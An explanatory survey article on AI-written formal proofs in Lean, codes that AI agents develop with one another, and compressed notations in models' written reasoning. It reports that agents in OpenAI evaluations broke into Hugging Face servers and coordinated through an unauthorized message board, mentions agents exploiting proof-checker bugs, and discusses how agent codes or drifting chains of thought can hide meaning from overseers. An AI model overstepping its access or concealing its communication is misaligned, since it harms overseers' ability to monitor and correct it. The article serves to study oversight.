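In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. Around 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. OpenAI has withdrawn three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

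The same methods apply to ordinary programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Engineers already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the researchers turned the fuzzing tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved in Rocq, an older relative of Lean, that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error.

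There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test them all. The proofs for a program of 18,000 machine instructions take about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. They apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, one family of chips. A program without memory errors can still compute the wrong answer. For a compression routine in Linux, Claude also proved the stronger property that the code follows its published specification.

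### What a passed check leaves open

Xena recommends asking four questions about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI wrote: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the formal statement, and whether the proof is valid. A computer can largely check the last three, but the first requires someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean.

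The blog gives a plausible formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, but would reject any attempted proof. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous, because Lean would then accept a proof. If the author had typed n < 0 instead of n ≥ 3, no natural number n would meet the condition, and a one-line proof would appear to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

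In OpenAI's release, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code always covered the main result, so readers who treat the presence of Lean code as a guarantee are at fault. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

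Lean itself can also have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one in a function that extracts parts of strings. For an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled program returned the whole original string. Lean could therefore prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean could also prove Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The fault was outside the kernel, and exploiting it required an extra axiom that treats the output of compiled code as correct. Lean lists this axiom when a user checks what a theorem depends on.

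In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) compiled the 17 million lines with Lean 4.33.1, which still had this fault. But the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the trick.

Researchers also found several bugs in the kernel in 2026, as AI models became good at looking for them. Some people worried that an agent told to prove a theorem might exploit such a bug instead. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen any agent do this without being asked, but wrote a new checker in response. The checker has been formally proved never to accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. It accepted the Riemann proof as well. Anyone who doubts the result must now doubt that set theory is consistent, that the proof of the checker is correct or that the computers worked properly, so the result has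 stronger support than most published mathematics.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read 17 million lines and less than three days to read the compact version, but nobody understands mathematics at that speed. Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long" and plans to work on understanding and simplifying it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page account in ordinary mathematical prose with the help of three AI systems. The computer had certified every step, but the November 22 version of this account was still incomplete, because it reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses without proving any of them outright.

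In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) worry that people will produce formal proofs that nobody uses. After the company Math, Inc. released AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the mathematicians already working on a formal proof tried to clean it up, but found it easier to throw the code away and start again, still with help from AI. When OpenAI solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in September, the Lean proof removed most doubt about the answer, but Avigad and colleagues call the accompanying prose mostly incomprehensible.

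Kevin Buzzard, one of these writers, leads a separate project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic that machine-written formal proofs are now robust enough for others to build on. Six weeks later, he and his co-authors wrote that Claude's 13 million lines probably have little ongoing value. These judgements are compatible, because anyone can safely use a theorem that the kernel has accepted, but mathematicians hope to gain something else from a proof of a result they already believed, such as better concepts or a route to a generalization.

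AI-written mathematics can provide this too. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's work on distances between points in the plane and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, both of which other mathematicians have since extended. They do not blame Lean for the failures. They want a good Lean library, and they expect both people and AI systems to work from it.

A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to read. Sernau's rewritten proof has a second edition for human readers, which at 300,000 lines is about four times as long as the compact one.

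### Definitions that machines add

A formal language grows when its users define new terms. In library learning, a program does this for itself by looking for pieces of code that are worth naming and reusing. The usual test is whether a definition makes the total shorter:

total length = length of the library + length of all programs written with it

An expression of 12 symbols that occurs in ten programs takes 120 symbols in total. Defining it under a one-symbol name takes 13 symbols, and using the name ten times takes 10 more, which reduces the total to 23.

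DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, alternated between solving small programming problems and searching its solutions for shared parts to add to its library of functions. Later functions could build on earlier ones. For example, DreamCoder created a function that finds the nth largest number in a list, then sorted lists by calling that function for each position in turn. The functions had no meaningful names, so people had to work out what each was for.

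In 2023 Gabriel Grand and colleagues built LILO, in which a language model writes programs, a separate algorithm turns their shared parts into new functions, and the language model names and documents those functions. LILO solved more problems than DreamCoder. The names and descriptions improved its results because they helped the language model use the functions correctly. This is evidence that readable notation can help machines as well as people, at least when the machines learned from human text.

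Claude's agents also defined concepts for themselves while proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A larger effort is Tau Ceti, a library built on Mathlib. According to Lean's website, people set its direction, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

Lean's kernel cannot check whether a definition captures the intended concept. If someone defined a prime as any odd number greater than 1, Lean would accept a proof that 9 is prime. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry, in a form that relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti. Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof exists. If the code defined one of the groups wrongly, the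 list would probably be incomplete, which would make the theorem false and impossible to prove.

That reasoning works for a theorem as demanding as this one, but we would learn much less about the definitions from an easy theorem. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that preparing definitions and theorem statements for people to audit was harder than producing the proofs. The software team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until they were readable.

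Machines extend formal languages mainly by adding vocabulary. The grammar and logic of Lean stayed the same in the Riemann proof. This makes it easier for people to keep up, because they can trace an unfamiliar term back through its definition to terms they know, though this may still take a long time.

### Should AI have a language of its own?

Programming languages have many features that exist to help human readers, such as indentation and spelled-out keywords. In 2024, Zhensu Sun and colleagues removed some of these from Python to make SimPy, a version for language models. The same tasks took 13.5% fewer tokens with CodeLlama and 10.4% fewer with GPT-4, and models could perform as well as they did with ordinary Python, or better. Every SimPy program has an exact Python equivalent with the same structure, so SimPy is a new notation for an existing formalism, and its benefit is a modest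 saving in tokens.

In *How Should We Talk to AIs?* (2015), Stephen Wolfram made a more ambitious case for a computational language shared by people and AI systems. He argued that English becomes as convoluted as a legal document when used to specify anything complicated. AI systems could not simply exchange their internal representations, because these would differ with training. They would need symbols, and they would keep adding new ones, because networks learn distinctions that people have no words for. English could only give each new concept an arbitrary name. In a structured language, a term could carry its definition or a set of examples, and any machine could run the result without interpreting it first.

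Wolfram's candidate was the Wolfram Language, which his own company sells, and he admits that he may see uses for it everywhere because it is his own tool. He also wrote before language models could follow long instructions in English, an ability that has weakened the first part of his case. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, people guided the agents with occasional remarks about which part to do next, and the agents themselves relied on descriptions in ordinary language. When a task needs precision, models can translate it into Python or Lean, which have plenty of examples for them to learn from. A new language would start with almost no examples and would have to be good enough to make up for that.

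Wolfram's point about running a text without interpreting it has held up much better. Lean already does this for mathematics. Its terms carry their definitions, and two machines that check the same proof should reach the same result. This works because mathematicians spent centuries making their concepts exact. Wolfram wanted to go further and express people's beliefs and mental states in symbols, a project he compares to the "philosophical languages" of the 1600s. Nobody has rules that would let a computer check whether a doctor was clever, and a new notation would not provide them.

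## Codes that AI agents develop with one another

People designed Python and Lean, and AI systems have mostly extended them with new definitions. Agents that need to cooperate can also develop an emergent code, a system of signals that nobody designed and that the agents settle on through use. Linguists began simulating such codes on computers to study how human language might have evolved. More recently, researchers have asked whether AI agents that already know English will abandon it when they talk to one another.

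### A convention for two objects

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest setting in *Convention* (1969). In his signalling game, a sender sees an object and sends a signal to a receiver, who cannot see the object and has to guess what it is. Both win if the guess is right. Suppose the object is either a red circle or a blue one, with equal probability, and the only signals are A and B. The sender has four possible strategies, since each object can get either signal, and the receiver also has four. That makes 16 combinations:

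- Two always win. The sender uses A for red and B for blue, or the reverse, and the receiver follows the same convention.
- Two always lose, because the receiver follows the opposite convention.
- Twelve win half the time, because the sender always sends the same signal or the receiver always makes the same guess.

Neither winning convention is better than the other, so the players have to find one through play. They can do this by choosing each move by lottery. Every option starts with one ticket, and each win adds a ticket for the options that led to it. If the first object is red and, by chance, the sender sends A and the receiver guesses red, the sender's chance of using A for red rises from 1/2 to 2/3, as does the receiver's chance of guessing red after A. B is now the better signal for blue, because the receiver guesses blue half the time after B but only a third of the time after A.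 The players are therefore more likely to settle on using A for red and B for blue.

With two equally likely objects, players who learn this way always reach a perfect code in the long run. With more objects, they can settle on an imperfect code, for example by using one signal for two objects and two signals for a third.

### Agents that started with no language

Most experiments of the past decade used neural networks with no earlier training in language. *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) reviews this work. In the most common version of the game, the receiver picks the object from several candidates. In another, it reconstructs the object from the message.

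Discrete signals make neural networks harder to train, because training works by tracing how a small change in each weight would affect the result, and a choice between A and B does not change gradually. Researchers get around this either by rewarding whole choices through trial and error or by treating the choice as a blend of A and B when computing how to adjust the weights. The codes in these experiments are discrete because the researchers required it, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether networks would use discrete signals if they were free to send vectors.

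In 2017 Igor Mordatch of OpenAI and Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, placed agents in a simulated world with coloured landmarks. An agent's private goal might be to get another agent to go to a certain landmark. A reward that favoured a small vocabulary helped the agents develop separate symbols for the action, the landmark and the agent that should act. When the researchers removed the symbols, agents directed one another by gaze or pushing. Templeton, in *An A.I. Just Developed Its Own New Language*, called the results "roughly grammatical" and compared the wordless signals to body language.

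Satwik Kottur and colleagues showed in the same year that such results depend heavily on the set-up. One agent had to learn two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, by questioning another agent that could see it. With a large vocabulary, the answering agent could give every object its own symbol, which worked for familiar objects but mostly failed for new ones. The agents developed a compositional code that also worked for new objects only after the researchers limited the vocabulary and erased the answering agent's memory between questions. If it kept its memory, the answering agent could use one symbol to mean different things in its first and second answers.

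Human languages tend to have short words for common things. If red comes up 90% of the time and blue 10%, a code with one letter for red and three for blue averages 1.2 letters per message, while the reverse averages 2.8. In 2019 Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues found that neural agents gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages. Senders tended to produce long messages even before training, receivers could tell long messages apart more easily, and the game had no penalty for length. When the researchers added one, the agents used short messages for frequent inputs, as human languages do.

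Some later experiments use richer tasks. In one game in *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), two agents search a grid of 25 squares that contains two items. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it and knows the score of only one item. They succeed if they both pick up the higher-scoring item at the same moment, so each needs information from the other.

### What happened to Facebook's bots

Facebook's negotiating bots of 2017, by contrast, started from English. Researchers trained them on dialogues of people dividing up books, hats and balls, where each side had its own private values for the items. The bots then practised on each other for a reward that depended on the deal and not on the wording. Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Neuralese in plain English* that the bots began to diverge from human language when both were learning from each other. The researchers therefore kept one bot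 fixed after training it on human dialogue and let only the other continue learning.

Facebook's researchers changed the experiment because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people. Some newspapers reported instead that the company had shut the bots down for inventing a secret language. The odd messages repeated phrases such as "to me" many times, and it is unclear whether the number of repetitions meant anything. Divergence from English is therefore weak evidence of a new code. Researchers also have to show that the receiver acts differently when the signal changes.

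### How to measure compositional structure

A code can work perfectly and still be a list of unrelated labels. Bailey and colleagues found that recent studies mostly test for compositional structure in two ways. One is topographic similarity, which checks whether similar objects get similar messages. Here are two codes for the same four objects:

| Object | Regular code | Scrambled code |
|---|---|---|
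| red circle | AC | AC |
| red square | AD | BD |
| blue circle | BC | BC |
| blue square | BD | AD |

In the regular code, the first letter gives the colour and the second gives the shape. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation, across all pairs of objects, between the number of features in which the objects differ and the number of letters in which their messages differ. Its maximum is 1.

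For the regular code, the counts match for all six pairs, so the score is 1. The scrambled code scores −0.5. For example, a red circle and a blue square differ in both features but only one letter, while a red circle and a red square differ in one feature but both letters.

Small experiments can produce high scores by luck. There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects, and eight of them score 1, so a sender that assigned messages at random would have a one-in-three chance of appearing perfectly compositional. With eight objects that differ in colour, shape and size, and eight three-letter messages made from two letters, the chance falls to 48 in 40,320, or one in 840.

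The measure can also miss real structure. If a sender wrote the colour first in some messages and the shape first in others, a person could still work out the meaning, but the letters would no longer line up. Bailey and colleagues want researchers to extend the measure to codes with synonyms or free word order.

The other common test is generalization. For instance, researchers leave blue squares out of training and then check whether the agents can communicate about them. This is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity, because it tests whether the agents can use familiar parts in a new combination.

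Bailey and colleagues conclude that compositional codes emerge only when agents have fewer symbols than meanings, because otherwise they have no need to combine symbols. Periodically resetting the receiver also helps, perhaps because each new receiver has to learn the code from scratch and a regular code is easier to learn. Most of the evidence comes from small networks in simple environments.

Researchers can use language models to study what happens when agents with a full human language have reasons to depart from it. They can't use them to study how compositional structure arises from nothing, because the models have already learned it from human text.

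### An alien patient and a doctor on the telephone

*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for experiments of this kind. Its main scenario involves a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that emits sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. A stranger who knows nothing about Veyru medicine is with the patient, and has to describe the symptoms by telephone to a doctor who knows the treatments, then carry out the doctor's instructions. The patient gets worse if the two take too long to communicate.

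*AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes agents that began in plain English and developed a code without being told to. In one experiment, an instruction shrank over several rounds from a full sentence to "@D8fB", and the other agent still understood and acted on it.

New codes appeared only under three conditions:

- **Pressure to be efficient.** Time spent communicating had to harm the patient.
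- **A chance to confer.** Between rounds the agents needed a "postmortem", in which they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions.
- **A strong model.** Only agents running on the most capable models came up with new codes.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the codes as compositional and morphologically productive, which makes them more than fixed lists of abbreviations. "Morphologically productive" means that agents could build new words from smaller parts, as English speakers can build "unclickable" from "un-", "click" and "-able" without having heard it before.

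Learning an existing code requires less than inventing one. Newcomers took an active part in learning a code and could do so by watching others use it, without a postmortem to explain it. Even agents on weaker models, which could not have invented a code, learned one. A code that one strong team develops could therefore spread to many other agents.

### New language or encoded English?

Opaque strings may be a code for an existing language rather than a new language. In the nineteenth century, companies that paid for telegrams by the word bought code books in which a single word stood for a whole sentence. Outsiders could not understand these telegrams, but anyone with the book could turn them back into English. "@D8fB" might work in the same way, since the agents had first given the instruction it stands for as an English sentence.

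The compositional structure could come from a systematic way of abbreviating English, which would also have parts that combine by rules. Newcomers learn the code from use alone, but they also know English and may be working out which phrases the strings replace. Better evidence for a new language would be a sign that groups situations in a way no short English phrase captures, and that other agents correctly extend to cases they had not discussed.

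On present evidence, the simpler explanation is that the agents are encoding English. The alien's illness is unfamiliar, but people wrote the scenario in ordinary language, and the agents have a limited number of symptoms and treatments to discuss. Longer interactions might produce codes with their own concepts.

The distinction matters for oversight because encoded English can be turned back into English once someone has the dictionary. The postmortems may well contain that dictionary, if the agents use ordinary words there to agree on their abbreviations. An overseer who has only the messages sent during the rounds could try giving them to another language model, since weaker models learned the codes from use. But the translation might be unreliable, because an agent may respond correctly to a signal without being able to explain it.

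Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) adds the practical concern that people sometimes need to take over from an agent on a team, and cannot do so if they don't understand what the team has already agreed.

### What a notebook does for a code

Unlike the agents in GlossoGen, which could discuss their conventions, those in *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) could communicate only through the signals themselves. The sender and the receiver both ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The eight objects varied in color (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw four of the objects, and the sender learned which one was the target. The receiver had to pick it out after seeing a message of two or three letters, and then both learned the right answer. Random guessing would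 be right 25% of the time.

Both agents could always see the last 20 rounds. The researchers compared five designs for any further memory, using three-letter messages made from three letters, which allow 27 signals. Accuracy in the final 50 rounds was:

| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A public table of successful signals, kept by the game itself | 83% |
| None | 66% |
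| A private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 65% |
| A private list of ten entries, edited one at a time | 53% |
| The same list with a general note on strategy | 46% |

The lists did badly because outdated entries piled up and contradicted newer ones. The general notes didn't help because they soon just repeated the instructions.

The notebook made no difference here, but it did in other tests. With two-letter messages drawn from five letters, which allow 25 signals, agents with notebooks reached 87% accuracy and those without reached 75%. With 64 signals, the figures were 76% and 58%. Written conclusions apparently helped more than a longer record of past rounds. When Talebirad and colleagues showed agents without notebooks 40 past rounds instead of 20, their accuracy with 64 signals stayed at 52%, while an agent with a notebook reached 94% when it could see only ten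 rounds.

With exactly eight signals for eight objects, both designs scored only 54%. Eight signals are just enough for a perfect code, which leaves no room for mistakes. If a sender picks a signal for each object at random, the chance that all eight differ is 8!/8⁸, or about one in 400. With 25 signals, it is about 29%. When two objects share a signal, a sender with spare signals can move one of them to an unused signal. With only eight, the agents have to discover which signal the clash has left free and agree to use it, which they rarely managed.

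Few of the codes were compositional. Most agents kept lists that matched whole messages to whole objects. One sender wrote the key "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" in its notebook. It usually sent colour and shape, and added size only if necessary. Its receiver still memorized whole messages, and got 88% right by ruling out candidates that did not fit. So a sender can build messages from meaningful parts that its receiver doesn't recognize, and an analysis of the messages alone would miss this.

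A drawback of the notebooks was that some senders kept reassigning signals to different objects, which made the receiver's knowledge out of date. Talebirad and colleagues suggest telling senders to treat established meanings as fixed, but have not yet tested this. Their results are tentative because they used one model and ran most settings only once. Even the comparisons with 25 and 64 signals used only three runs each.

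The notebooks and the public table are convenient for an overseer, though. Messages such as "AD" are meaningless on their own, but an overseer can read the key in the notebook. With 27 signals, the public table was both the easiest design to inspect and the most accurate.

### Ordinary words with local meanings

Some departures from English look ordinary, such as newly coined names. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2026) tracked such names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts. The messages came from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Agents coined many names in all three settings, but few became shared. Agents were more likely to adopt a name they had encountered often, and adoption was highest close to the agent that coined it. In the towns and on Moltbook,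 short names did better than long ones.

Many of the names that spread quickly referred to tools and proposals. Agents in the towns built 50 tools that any agent could call by name once the town had voted to register them, and 29 of these were used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. In one town, "clean null" came to mean a claim for which a proper test had found no effect. An agent then used CLEAN_NULL as a result code in a grading tool. Anyone reading that code would need to know the tool's criteria for a proper test.

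Other expressions were more figurative. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, reports that agents in an experiment called Emergence World began to call independent reviewers "cold hands", although nobody had told them to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. This helps explain a sentence that Downes (2026) quotes in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*: "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". The words are all ordinary English, but their dictionary definitions don't explain the sentence, which presumably describes a paper that improved after each of three independent reviews.

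Baronchelli and colleagues also ran a controlled test of how such meanings arise. Populations of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen, a family of Chinese models, called the objects "red" or "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new populations, the researchers compared the words agents used in the final 20 rounds. Two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for agents from different populations.

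Objects in one population have no natural counterparts in another, so for the second figure the researchers paired them in whatever way produced the most agreement. If two populations had used the same six words but attached them to different objects, this pairing would have made their vocabularies match. The low figure therefore suggests that populations mostly settled on different words, or spread the same words over the objects in different ways. Even within a population, two agents used different words more than a third of the time.

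Copying may be enough to explain how many such conventions spread. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) analyses 1,201 usernames that AI agents chose on a wiki during a test. Nobody had told the agents what to call themselves, and they combined pieces such as Open, AI, Agent and Scout into names like Sector61ScoutJan12. The names contain 4,128 pieces in total, but only 256 different ones, so agents introduced about one new piece for every five names.

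The proposed explanation is a simple model in which each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last 30 names with probability 1 − ε, and makes up a new piece with the small probability ε. If 20% of the last 30 names contain Scout, about 20% of newcomers will use it too. In this model, pieces gain and lose popularity by chance, not because they are useful or meaningful. The same model fits changes in the popularity of human first names. A shared expression alone is therefore not evidence that agents have found a better way to communicate.

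Some names do help agents coordinate. During OpenAI evaluations in July 2026, agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. According to an investigation by the evaluator METR that Baronchelli cites, about 1,200 agents shared over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. One agent coined RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and another used the name for a system that logged resets of their environment. Agents also wrote HOLD and VETO to try to stop actions that affected shared infrastructure. A reader could easily guess roughly what these words meant, but would have to see what agents did next to know whether a VETO stopped an action.

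### Words for sensor readings

English has few words for some of what machines need to communicate, such as the echoes that a sonar receives or the distances that a laser scanner measures. Researchers in Brussels and Namur therefore let agents invent words for their own measurements. The study appeared in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026, and Zhang's Chinese news report *没有人类教授语言，没有预设交流规则，AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* (2026) describes the method. Agents talk in pairs, make up words when they lack them, and adjust the words and their meanings according to whether each exchange succeeds. Over many such exchanges, the whole population comes to share a vocabulary.

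Each word has a prototype, a typical example that the agent describes by its measurements. Suppose, in a simplified, made-up case, that an agent uses the word "bado" for wines with about 13.0% alcohol. If it successfully uses the word for a wine with 13.4%, it might move the prototype a tenth of the way, to 13.04%. If the exchange fails, it might become less likely to use "bado" for such wines. Over many exchanges, the agents develop similar words and prototypes that fit the wines.

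This arrangement also works when agents' sensors differ. If another agent's instrument always reads 0.3 points too high, its prototype for "bado" will settle at around 13.3%. The two agents can then use the same discrete word for the same wines even though their measurements don't match. Exchanging raw measurements would confuse them, much as one language model's activation vectors are usually meaningless to another.

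The team tested the method on 37 datasets, including the chemical properties of wines, NASA data on planets around other stars, and pictures of birds and faces, and the agents developed working vocabularies for many kinds of data. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions* (Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues, 2024), introduced a way for a population to agree, without a central authority, on words for arbitrary things its members observe.

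People can look up what each word stands for, because its prototype is connected to the sensor data. In the wine example, an engineer who had never seen "bado" could look at its prototype and find a range of alcohol content. This is possible because the agents are designed to store meanings as measurements instead of leaving them implicit in a network's weights. Whether people can interpret a prototype also depends on the measurements. They understand alcohol content, but they might not understand a prototype built from hundreds of numbers computed from a picture of a face.

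### What keeps messages readable

The experiments suggest that agents are likely to develop a code when they have a reason to keep messages short and the same agents face the same task many times. If an abbreviation takes 60 tokens to explain and saves 25 each time, it has saved more tokens than it used by its third use. Companies that run teams of agents pay for every token and wait for it to arrive, so the pressure in the alien-patient task also exists outside the laboratory. Similar pressure may affect the text that a model writes for itself. For a task that comes up only once, however, agents have little reason to use anything other than English.

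Agents in GlossoGen developed codes only when they had strong models and time to confer, as well as pressure to keep messages short. But agents in Emergence World developed slang without any reward for brevity, and imitation can spread a usage whether or not it shortens messages. Developers who remove the pressure for short messages can therefore expect fewer opaque strings, but still some local meanings.

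Requiring agents to communicate with outsiders can keep them closer to ordinary language. Downes reports that agents in the simulated towns used less jargon when they ran on different companies' models. But the effect depends on whether the outsiders adapt. Facebook's fixed bot, a model of human dialogue, kept its partner closer to ordinary language because it could not learn a new code. The newcomers in GlossoGen learned the code instead. Resetting receivers, which made codes more regular in the older experiments, may make a code easier for agents to learn without making it more like English.

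Developers could include a person or a fixed model of ordinary language in each team, and reward the other agents only if that member can follow the conversation. This would make the team somewhat less efficient, and agents under enough pressure might find ways around this requirement. A dictionary would reduce efficiency less. Developers could require agents to record every new abbreviation in a public table, as in the experiment by Talebirad and colleagues, and have the system reject messages that use unlisted ones.

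A dictionary check would catch "@D8fB" more easily than "clean null", because a program can recognize a string that is not English but cannot easily notice a familiar word used in an unfamiliar sense. For such words, Baronchelli recommends reading what agents write alongside what they do. Codes that agents adopt to conceal something are even harder to detect, because the messages may look entirely ordinary and the agents have a reason to keep any key out of the record.

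## Shorthand in a model's own written reasoning

Only the model that wrote a chain of thought needs to understand it, so it could move much further from ordinary language than a message between agents, which the recipient must be able to act on. Developers can cause this deliberately by having a model invent a compact notation. It can also happen through linguistic drift, in which a model's written reasoning gradually departs from ordinary language during training. In both cases the reasoning is still text, unlike reasoning carried in vectors.

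### Notations that models invent on request

Pei, Huang and Wang (2026), in *When LLMs Develop Languages*, had language models invent notations for reasoning in fewer tokens. The model describes each notation on a card of 500 to 2,000 tokens, which contains:

- a list of symbols
- a simple grammar for combining them
- rules for using them, including checks for mistakes
- the reasoning step that each symbol or template stands for
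- a record of how accurate and how long the resulting answers were, which questions the notation suits and where it tends to fail

The cards then go through several generations:

1. **Generation.** The model sees worked examples and writes about 100 different cards.
2. **Testing.** It answers new questions with each card, and the researchers record which answers are right and how many tokens they take.
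3. **Mutation.** The model receives the shortest correct answers, together with the cards behind them, and revises or combines those cards. The best cards pass to the next generation unchanged.

Pei and colleagues normally used the fifth generation. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

The model first assigns a new question to one or two categories, such as algebra or history. It then reads a one-line summary of each card in those categories and writes a short plan. For 2x + 3 = 11, it plans to use one algebra card and make a single attempt. For harder questions, the model can try several cards and take a majority vote, or pass the result from one card to another. For example, a physics card might reduce a question about a force and a mass to a = F/m, and an algebra card would then do the calculation.

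### A correct answer from a wrong formula

One competition problem asks how many ways eight people can sit around a circular table if none of three particular people may sit next to each other. Rotations of the same seating count once. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, normally filled a page and got this wrong. With a card for mathematics it wrote the left-hand column below:

| What the model wrote | In words | Value |
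|---|---|---|
| Cs n = 8, Cs k = 3 | eight people, three to keep apart | |
| St1 total = (n - 1)! | ways to seat all eight | 5,040 |
| St2 fix = (n - k - 1)! | ways to seat the other five | 24 |
| St3 gap = (n - k) | gaps between those five | 5 |
| Re ways = total * fix * gap | the result | 604,800 |
| An "Total ways = 1440" | the answer | 1,440 |

The answer of 1,440 is right, but the formula gives 604,800. A correct solution seats the other five people in 24 ways and puts the three into separate gaps in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways, for a total of 24 × 60 = 1,440. The model therefore did not get its answer by following its own notation. It may have calculated the number internally, or memorized it, since the problem comes from a public collection. The card is also an imperfect notation in Goodman's sense, because it uses "At" for the area of both a triangle and a trapezoid.

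### What the notations save

With Qwen3-8B, the results on seven sets of questions were:

| Questions | Accuracy, plain chain of thought | Accuracy, invented notation | Tokens, plain | Tokens, notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic and professional knowledge) | 60.2% | 60.4% | 276 | 96 |
| GPQA (expert-level science) | 49.1% | 47.7% | 1,085 | 228 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 90.9% | 91.2% | 243 | 89 |
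| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 87.2% | 86.8% | 878 | 257 |
| AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 46.1% | 43.7% | 4,234 | 2,361 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 77.8% | 77.8% | 75 | 35 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 66.4% | 66.4% | 134 | 48 |

Pei and colleagues report an overall saving of three to six times, but for this model it ranges from 1.8 times on AIME to 4.8 times on GPQA. The notations do more than shorten the model's reasoning. When the researchers only limited its length, the model scored 78.4% on MATH-500 with 423 tokens, which is less accurate and longer than with the notations.

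These counts exclude the instructions, which add roughly 500 to 2,000 tokens for the model to read with each question. Reading a token costs less than writing one, and a server can store the processed cards for reuse. After discounting for both, Pei and colleagues count 121 tokens against 331 on MMLU-Pro and 283 against 890 on MATH-500. Without reuse, the saving can disappear. If reading costs a fifth as much as writing, 1,000 tokens of instructions cost as much as 200 written tokens, but the notation saves only 180 tokens on an average MMLU-Pro question. Developing the cards also took several days on eight graphics processors, so the method makes sense only for a system that answers many similar questions.

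Pei and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the length of the reasoning:

expected tokens ≥ information needed about the answer ÷ the most information one token can reveal

This limit is very weak. With ten equally likely options, getting 60% right requires about 1.1 bits, and a single token that names an option can carry 3.3 bits. The formula would therefore allow an answer with no written reasoning. A stricter limit comes from the number of steps that must be done in order, as in the card shuffles, where models that wrote too few steps failed. That may be why the saving is smallest on AIME.

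As Pei and colleagues stress, the models drew on mathematical symbols, abbreviations and programming conventions they had already learned from human text. The cards that survive selection rarely contain arbitrary strings. In the seating problem, a reader who knows factorials can follow the notation well enough to find the mistake.

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) removed much of this inheritance by giving Qwen3-8B new tokens with no prior meaning and training it to reason in short sequences of them. Shuffling those tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%, while shuffling the reasoning of a version trained to use words lowered it from 92.6% to 81.6%. The paper calls this compelling evidence of compositional behaviour. It shows that order matters, but order can matter even when symbols have no separate meanings, as with the digits of a telephone number.

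### What keeps a chain of thought close to English

A model's written reasoning can drift away from ordinary language even if nobody asks for a new notation. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The wording of the reasoning does not affect the reward. In *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret*, Andresen compares this with human languages, which change slowly because children have to understand their parents. The Old English *gesælig*, meaning roughly "blessed", took about a thousand years to become "silly". A chain of thought has no listeners who need to understand it, so its wording can change faster.

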